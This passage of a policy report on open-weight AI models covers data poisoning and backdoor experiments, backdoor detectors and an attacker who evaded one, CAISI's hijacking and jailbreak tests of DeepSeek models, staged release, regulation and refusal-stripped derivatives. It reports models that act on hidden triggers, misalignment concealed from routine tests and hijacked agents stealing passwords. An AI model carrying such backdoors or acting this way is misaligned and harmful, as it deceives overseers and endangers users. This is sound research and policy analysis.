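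Clarke and colleagues told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone had no effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

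Their explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model has little reason to connect German with the name. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. A simple formula gives the share of the hidden trait that the model learns:

share learned = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

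Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they match closely. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone produce 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the figure to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

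The effect also occurred with misbehaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training data. Under an ordinary instruction, only 4.5% of that second model's answers were misaligned, so a routine test would have missed most of the change.

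This undermines a natural way to audit data, which is to train a model on a suspicious batch alone and see whether anything goes wrong. The batch may do nothing until someone mixes it with the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues showed this only with two small language models, which they fine-tuned, and a simple image classifier, which they trained, so it is unclear how often it happens in the training of a leading model.

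### How well detectors work

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for open-weight models. It exploits the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
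2. It picks out strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It looks for strings that change the model's internal activity and output in the way triggers usually do.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if its behaviour changes enough.

An exact match is often unnecessary, because part of a trigger can set off the backdoor. But the last step requires a way to measure the change. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a reviewer testing for another behavior would have to write a new one.

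The scanner also works better for fixed phrases than for topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors appear in outputs too rarely for the scanner's first step to work.

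Other researchers look for the backdoor in the weights without running the suspect model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to produce a one-page summary of the words that a round of fine-tuning had affected most. An AI reviewer compared the summary with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Khilar ranked every word in the vocabulary by how unusually fine-tuning had changed the model's response to it, and checked whether the top word belonged to the trigger.

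A tester can also search a model for backdoors using only its inputs and outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports on feeding a model's output back to it as the next prompt, in the hope that the model will happen to produce the backdoor's trigger.

| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed replies | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
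| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | Not reported separately |
| Bulut's summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 models | 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%) |
| Khilar's word ranking | 14 of 14 triggers | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction, 2 of 6 before |
| Feeding output back | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |

These rates come from different models and backdoors, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the samples are also small. Zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a true rate as high as 25%. Feeding output back has a low chance of finding a trigger in a single attempt, but 100 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of finding one and about a 16% chance of raising a false alarm on a clean model.

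When backdoors are rare, even a scan with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean models. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 models on a public site contain a backdoor. At Bulut's rates, a scan would flag 85 of them, along with about 2,185 clean models, so roughly 96% of the flagged models would be clean. A flag would therefore justify a closer look but not a public accusation.

The weight-reading methods in Bulut and Khilar also require a trusted original, and clean fine-tuned versions of it, to compare with the suspect model. A hospital that pays a contractor to adapt a model it already trusts can make this comparison, but a government that receives Kimi K3 from Moonshot has no trusted original.

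Running the model can also reveal more backdoors than inspecting its weights. Bulut's AI reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoors when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks. It also found 41 of 48 in adapters, small sets of added weights that people often share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. It found none of those 48 when it had only the weights.

All these results come from fairly small models. Microsoft's scanner handled the largest, at 14 billion parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion. Khilar reports that TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works significantly less well on large, complex models.

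Most of the tests also involved attackers who were not trying to evade the detector. Khilar tried an attacker who knew the ranking method and penalised the model during training for leaving the traces that the method detects. The method then recovered no triggers, although the backdoor worked every time and the model was as accurate as before. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against careless or accidental poisoning than against a backdoor that a developer or government planned carefully.

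### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

Harmful behaviour is not always hidden. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

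In the table below, the jailbreak figures come from CAISI's own summary, and Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports the rest:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to steal login codes after a hijacking attempt | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |
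| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |

Ticong reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The DeepSeek figures in the table therefore apply to the weights, and an American company that hosts them without adding safeguards should expect similar behaviour. The figures do not cover what DeepSeek's app does with users' data or whether it adds filters. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the difference depends partly on what hosting services charge.

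The American figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI presumably tested those models through a service. If that service had filters, the 8% reflects the filters as well as the models. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between products, but it may exaggerate the difference between the weights.

American models can also be hijacked. CAISI helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 showed that not all Chinese models share DeepSeek's weakness.

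Political training may also affect a model's work on nonpolitical tasks. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. To a user, this looks like a backdoor triggered by a topic, though it could be an unintended effect of training. A scanner that looks for one fixed phrase might well miss it.

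### What published training data adds

A reviewer who finds such a behaviour can seldom tell from the weights where it came from. DeepSeek describes its training data only in words. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained the base version of V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. An outsider cannot count those pages or check what else the data included.

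Apertus is a fully open alternative. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Because outsiders can audit the training data, a reviewer who suspects a trigger phrase can search for documents that contain it and trace where they came from. Reviewers can also search the data to check a developer's claims about filtering. Researchers can use the training code to train small models with and without a suspicious set of documents and compare the results.

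The data makes an investigation easier but does not guarantee success. Finding 250 poisoned documents in a collection gathered from the web is very hard without a clue. Reading them may not help, since an auditor would have seen only a name and some numbers in Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples. A dishonest developer could also publish one dataset and train on another, or add undisclosed data to the published one. Repeating the whole training run would be the most direct check, but few reviewers could afford it for a large model.

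Choosing a model that is easy to audit may also mean accepting a weaker one. The first version of Apertus was well behind the leading models of its time. A public body that only needs to summarise letters might accept that, while a company that wants an advanced coding agent probably wouldn't.

### One standard for every model

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the US government work with American developers to write standards for testing whether a model is trustworthy. The standards would apply to any model, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". They would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and the government would consider models that passed safe. The article's author, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, predicts that no existing Chinese model would come close to passing.

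NIST could issue the standards but not make them binding. The author expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt them first, and federal buyers later. NIST already has an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement through CAISI (called CAISSI in its newest announcements). Test results could also justify legal restrictions on particular models. The author estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

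Such standards would fill a gap. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly said it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, before hosting it. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including the open Chinese ones, and it leaves the risk assessment to customers.

The proposal's weakest claim is that the presence of backdoors is "measurable". A tester can measure how often a set of known attacks succeeds against a model, but no existing detector can determine whether a large model contains a backdoor that its maker took care to hide. A pass would therefore not rule out a hidden backdoor. This limit applies equally to American and Chinese models.

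The criteria are also less neutral than they sound. A model would fail for repeating the views of an American adversary but not those of the American government, and American companies would help write tests that their Chinese competitors would have to pass. GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks suggests that some Chinese models might do better than the author predicts, at least on hijacking.

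A narrower standard would avoid most of these problems. It could require signed files in a format that cannot run code, and limit how often a shared set of hijacking attacks may succeed. For backdoors, it could require testers to report which detectors they used, how often those detectors work on models of similar size, and whether anyone outside the company has examined the training data.

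## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

After testing an open model, a reviewer knows roughly how dangerous it could become, how much effort it takes to undo its protections, and whether its files are safe to load. The developer must then decide who gets the model and in what form. If a fine-tuned version adds little to what people can do with existing open models, the developer has a good case for publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling. The decision is harder if the model is clearly more dangerous, and the developer can then keep the weights private, or widen access in stages and stop if something goes wrong.

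### Stages between closed and open

Thinking Machines describes a staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on July 31, 2026, about two weeks after Inkling's weights came out. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues describe a similar range of options, including downloads for approved users only.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still stop |
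|---|---|---|
| Service for selected defenders | Send prompts and look for weaknesses in their own systems | Any request, any account or the whole trial |
| Monitored service for the public | Send prompts and build products | The same, but with many more users to watch |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own version on the developer's servers | Harmful training jobs, and use of the resulting versions |
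| Weights for approved users | Study and change the model, and run it privately if they can download it | New approvals, but not the use of downloaded copies |
| Full publication | All of this, without permission | Use of its own service only |

Thinking Machines would let defenders use a model first, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model that finds and repairs software flaws.

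The company argues that hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. It sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Customers can adapt a hosted model to their own work, but a hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines can't use it. Hosted fine-tuning also allows more misuse than prompting alone, because customers may train away some of the model's refusals.

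Letting approved users download the weights carries most of the risk of publishing them, since any one user can leak the file to everyone. If researchers study the weights on the developer's servers instead, the developer keeps the file and can end their access.

Thinking Machines also wants a period of monitored public use to learn how people might misuse the model once the controls are gone. This should reveal careless misuse. But someone planning a serious attack would do better to wait for the weights, which they can use unobserved.

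Under this plan, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, which may mean not publishing the model. A model it holds back now might become safe enough to publish once defences improve.

### GLM-5.3: weights two weeks after launch

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3* (2026), by noze, a technology company that builds security tools, quotes Z.ai's promise to "release the weights in two weeks after launch", or around August 28. Z.ai has since published them.

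Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise hacking tasks, so the improvement can't have been a complete surprise. According to the card, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than 20 points above GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but well below the closed model Claude Fable 5, which scored 78.0%. Defenders therefore had a lot to gain from a delay.

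Accounts differ on who got the model first. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and finally released the weights. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported on launch day that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan already had access to the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for the partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. Both accounts could therefore be true, since subscribers may have had a more restricted version.

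Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The restriction was temporary, however. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

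One reason to delay is that further testing might change the decision. In simple terms, testing for this purpose is worthwhile if:

p × q × H > D

Here p is the chance that the tests find a serious problem, q is the chance that the developer then fixes it or withholds the weights, H is the harm avoided, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose p is 2%, H is $500 million and D is $2 million. The delay is then worthwhile only if q is above 20%. Z.ai announced a release date before the tests had finished, which suggests q was low, though it could still have postponed the release.

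A delay also gives defenders time to fix flaws, even if the developer will release the weights regardless. Z.ai keeps a public register of vulnerabilities that it and its partners have found with its models. On August 18, noze counted 2,436 entries, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were still under embargo. Software makers commonly get 90 days to fix a reported flaw before the finder publishes it, so two weeks was probably too short to fix many of the embargoed flaws, though some may already have had fixes. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could have used it to search for the same flaws.

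The model card gives benchmark scores but no findings from the security partners, so it doesn't show what they learned or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result. If Z.ai strengthened the model's refusals in those two weeks, this did little to protect the public copies, since Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards in most of their simulated tests. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Its licence leaves people largely free to do both. According to noze, it closely follows the permissive MIT licence and adds one condition, for model-hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue.

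### Four dimensions and three zones

Tse and colleagues propose a general way to decide when a model needs this kind of treatment. They ask developers to judge four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to groups with as much money and skill as the developer.
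- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country with well-maintained computer systems but not in one without them. This makes the threshold hard to apply to an open model, which becomes available in every country at once, and Tse and colleagues don't explain whose resilience should count.

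They set a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones because releasing the weights makes the first three dimensions worse. Release ends oversight and gives every kind of misuser the model at the same time, including those who need someone else to remove the safeguards.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on a scale of hacking ability, and a well-funded group can add 15 points by fine-tuning it. A closed model that scores 55 may stay below the danger level, because its developer can prevent the fine-tuning. An open model with the same score could reach 70, so the threshold for open models should be 45 at most.

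This reduction applies to the score of the model as released. If testers have already fine-tuned the model as far as they can, their result already includes the 15 points, so subtracting them would count them twice. A smaller safety margin would still make sense, because someone else may do better than the testers.

The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even from modified versions, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, society can only strengthen its defences.

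The yellow zone differs most from its closed-model equivalent, because identity checks and filters can manage a moderate risk only until the developer publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the form of release, so a good result from a monitored service would not be enough to justify publishing the weights.

### What evidence would stop a release

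Neither Thinking Machines nor Tse and colleagues specify what evidence would justify or block the next stage. Thinking Machines lists this as an open question, along with how to treat uncertainty and how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish stop conditions later. Tse and colleagues take their definitions of unacceptable outcomes from an earlier framework but recommend a "holistic judgment" for open models. They do not quantify how much lower the threshold should be for these models.

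False precision is worth avoiding because the tests are uncertain and society's defences are hard to measure. But a developer with a launch date and impatient customers can persuade itself that almost any result is good enough. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, yet outsiders cannot use their method to check whether Z.ai should have waited two weeks or six months.

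Even rough conditions for release would help if the developer published them before testing. The developer of a model like GLM-5.3 might promise to withhold the weights if a fine-tuned version could take over more than a tenth of the programs in a private test, or until software makers had fixed 90% of the critical flaws the developer's partners found. Both numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could see whether the developer had kept its promise.

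### Export controls

If a model failed its tests and the developer still intended to publish the weights, an American official might first consider export controls. The Commerce Department used them against closed models in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, as Alan Rozenshtein explained in Lawfare. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

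The legal basis for that letter is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the release of technology, whereas users of a hosted model see only its answers. Handing over the weights is probably a release, so an order against an open developer would avoid this objection. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so Commerce would have to act before publication. A later order might have no legal force or practical effect.

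No rule currently in force covers weights either. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some closed models but not open ones, as Just Security noted. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it was dropping it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19.

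US export controls do little to directly stop foreign developers from releasing weights, because a Chinese company that uploads a model from China is not exporting it from the United States. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published GLM-5.3 while on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell it. The November rule tries to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power by requiring a licence for overseas data centres that use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. This may slow the training of future models, but it doesn't affect weights already released. It may also matter less for a model like GLM-5.3, since further training usually takes less computing power than training a model from scratch.

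Controls on American models can also drive customers to Chinese ones. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and marketed it as a model without borders, according to a later Lawfare article. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, but the order made its sales pitch more persuasive.

### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

Tse and colleagues see hosting sites as the natural place to control a model once its developer no longer can. A site could check the identity of people who download a dangerous model, and a cloud company could check who rents enough computing power to run it. Tse and colleagues don't propose a legal basis for these checks, and a general duty to carry them out would probably need a new law in the United States. The November export rule is a partial precedent. It requires data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies own or control their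 customers, but not which models those customers run.

For Chinese models, the president might try Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries' technology in American communications systems. Harvard Law Review calls the order a poor fit for the Anthropic case because it targets imports, but a Chinese model on an American website looks much more like an import. The Berman Amendment would still prevent the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials", and a court might well decide that published weights qualify.

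American law can reach a foreign developer's model when an American company such as Hugging Face hosts it, but not when a Chinese site such as ModelScope does. Even on Hugging Face, removing the original model's page would leave modified copies online. The page for GLM-5.3 links to 3 fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions, and there may be others that don't name the original.

Checks by cloud companies would also miss people who run models at home. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, but noze reports that the program colibri can run it with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. Running it this way is slow, so cloud checks would hinder an attack on thousands of targets more than a slow attack on one.

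Hosts could reasonably object that identity checks would burden many legitimate users for each criminal stopped, and that small sites could not afford to run them. Requiring checks only for the few most dangerous models would be easier to justify, but someone would have to test models to identify which ones those are.

### Procurement bans

A government can generally choose what it buys, so a procurement ban has the firmest legal basis of these measures. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report calling for one. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Restricting the use of these models by private power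 companies or hospitals would go beyond procurement and need separate legal authority.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen want to act before companies become equally dependent on Chinese AI.

A ban doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it does require buyers to know which model a product contains. That is difficult when anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending records reveal little about which models a company uses. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families and thought that replacing one model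 embedded in a larger system could take six months. The chairmen propose an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product.

Procurement bans protect the buyer from a model's faults but do little to stop other people from misusing it. The committees describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Restricting what the banks could buy would not have stopped the attacker.

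Cost is another objection. The committees acknowledge that American developers offer no open model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so contractors would have to pay more or accept a worse product. The committees also concede that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk that data will be sent to China. A ban based only on nationality could exclude a Chinese model that had passed every test while allowing an untested American one.

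### Licensing and free speech

Under a licensing scheme, developers would need permission before publishing weights above a certain level of danger. This would address the problem most directly, since the government could act on a test result before the weights were released. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such licensing power, so Congress would probably have to create it.

Any American scheme would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

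The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said the government might still regulate what code does. Supporters of open models can argue that researchers publish weights for others to study and build on, much as programmers share code. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and most people download them to run them. In this way weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the export rules already treat differently from source code.

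Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for the courts to settle the question. Courts have generally expected licensing schemes that affect speech to have clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt judicial review. These requirements would be sensible anyway, because developers need to know what they must prove and how long the decision will take. But clear criteria require a threshold, and neither Thinking Machines nor Tse and colleagues have yet provided one.

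A licence requirement would bind American developers much more tightly than foreign ones. The US government could refuse a licence to Z.ai and punish American companies that used its model, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights in China. Refusing or revoking a licence also would not affect copies people already had.

### The case against restriction

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights, and what a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. The June order made the second concern more concrete. Anthropic's customers around the world lost two models overnight because of a letter from a government that most of them had not elected. Nobody can withdraw an open model from a business that runs it on its own machines, so for such a business, the irreversibility of publication is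 a reason to prefer open models. A day after GLM-5.2 came out, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Restrictions would hinder safety research too. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights directly.

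Just Security argued in early 2025 that export controls on open models would probably be porous, disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. It recommended assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. Thinking Machines and Tse et al. now propose something similar. A government that can stop people from publishing model weights may also use that power for political reasons, particularly if its criteria are secret, as they are for the current American review framework.

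This case is very strong against a general ban and against any measure taken after publication. It is weaker against a short, mandatory delay for a model far more dangerous than every other open one, because the delay could give defenders more time. The United States could impose that delay only on developers within its reach, and their best open model trails the best Chinese one in Raschka's comparison. For now, an American licensing scheme would mostly delay models weaker than those anyone can download from China, though the ranking for hacking ability may differ. The case for a delay would be stronger if an American company prepared to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, or if Beijing adopted similar limits. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

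## Tracing copies and assigning responsibility for misuse

Soon after a developer publishes a model, other people start sharing altered versions of it, called derivative models. People make some of these only to remove the safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the model's refusals.

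*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) had put the number at about 7,000 eight months earlier. The two figures may come from different searches, so they are poor evidence of a decline. Counts based on labels also miss untagged altered models and may include several copies of the same model.

### What Hugging Face removes

The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbids content designed to damage or break into systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals will write malicious code for anyone who asks, but it will also help a crime novelist or a security team whose requests closed models have refused. The uploader's description is often the only sign of an altered model's purpose.

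In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the same uploader still offered another version without safeguards, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. A third version, from a different uploader, came with a claim that it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others up.

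Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model is just "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but was more worried about ready-made copies on a large site.

Removing a model from one site may only move it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that thousands of them reappeared on Hugging Face.

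### Documented harm

The best-documented misuse of altered open models is the production of child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the British charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The foundation calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run privately and without moderation. On one dark web forum, its analysts found 202 models that people had adapted for this purpose, some to imitate known victims.

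These totals don't show how much of the imagery came from open models. They also depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the foundation acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Better evidence comes from forums where offenders warn one another that cloud services could identify them.

For language models, much of the public evidence about misuse still comes from tests. In September, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Real cases are harder to find, though the attacker in the South Korean bank break-ins reportedly used a DeepSeek model. The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare, because developers have no logs of how people use private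 copies. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, wants governments to track the circulation of altered models as a national security concern.

### What tracing can reveal

Investigators may want to know which model produced a scam message, or which published model an altered file came from. Casper and colleagues review several techniques for answering these questions. Download counts are a rougher measure of how far a model has spread.

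| Method | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Download count | Interest in a model on one site | Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and private copies go uncounted |
| Watermark added as the model writes | Which model produced a text or image | The user switches off the software that adds it |
| Watermark or fingerprint in the weights | Whether a file is a copy of a particular model | Fine-tuning, compression or merging can erase many of these marks |
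| Heritage test | Which published model a derivative came from | Current tests handle merged and distilled models badly, and people can disguise a model's origin |

A fingerprint can work like a harmless backdoor. The developer trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then tries that prompt on a suspect model. Unlike a watermark in the text, this needs no cooperation from the person who runs the model, but the investigator needs access to the model.

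Heritage tests compare the weights of two models for signs of common training. Comparing one suspect file with 50 likely originals takes 50 tests, which is practical. Mapping a whole site is much harder. For n models, the number of pairs is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

The 6,500 labelled models alone make about 21 million pairs. If most pairs were unrelated and the test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a thousand, it would report roughly 21,000 false links.

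None of these methods identifies the person who used the model. Tracing a scam message successfully leads to the model's original developer, whose name was already public. Tracing can still help investigators connect several crimes or find who uploaded an altered version, and Tse and colleagues argue that it makes anonymous misuse harder. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such techniques in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, though a developer may use a fingerprint without announcing it.

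### An invented fraud

Suppose a company tests a fine-tuned version of a capable language model for hacking and biology, but not for fraud, and then publishes the model. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the result to a model-sharing site under the label "uncensored". A fraudster downloads it and uses it to pose as a bank in long, convincing conversations with pensioners, 40 of whom lose $10,000 each.

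| Party | What it knew | What it could foresee | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | People remove the safeguards from popular models | Some fraud, but not this one | Little, except by withholding the weights |
| Modifier | The model no longer refused requests | Some users would have bad intentions | Public access to this version |
| Host | The label, if anyone looked | The same as the modifier | Easy access through its own site |
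| User | Everything | The victims' losses | The whole fraud |

The developer's options are limited because fraud depends on general abilities, such as writing a persuasive letter, and a model without those abilities would be of little use to anyone.

The user has plainly committed a crime, but may be abroad, impossible to identify or unable to repay $400,000. The pensioners' lawyers will therefore consider whether the other three parties are liable.

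In any claim against them, the pensioners would normally have to prove causation by showing that they would have kept their money if the altered model had not been available. This would be difficult because fraudsters posed as banks long before language models existed, and an unaltered model might have written the same messages if nothing in the request revealed the fraud. The court would in effect have to estimate the altered model's marginal risk for a single crime.

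### The modifier

Criminal law works best against people who modify models and whose purpose is obvious. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to adapt or supply an article, including a program or data, knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud. Someone who modified a model and advertised it as a "scam assistant" would risk prison. But the hobbyist in the example removed refusals of every kind, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the purpose was fraud.

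Britain's new law on abuse imagery also depends on purpose. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised for such imagery will carry up to five years in prison. The offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not the original AI developers. Ministers can permit suitable organisations to hold such models for testing. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) adds that the offence applies to companies as well as individuals, and that the Act creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate images. When the Internet Watch Foundation published its report, no US federal law specifically banned models for generating abuse imagery, and the EU was still negotiating a ban.

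The EU's AI Act would probably not reach the hobbyist. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Inkling, a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose someone removed its refusals by fine-tuning on 10 million tokens:

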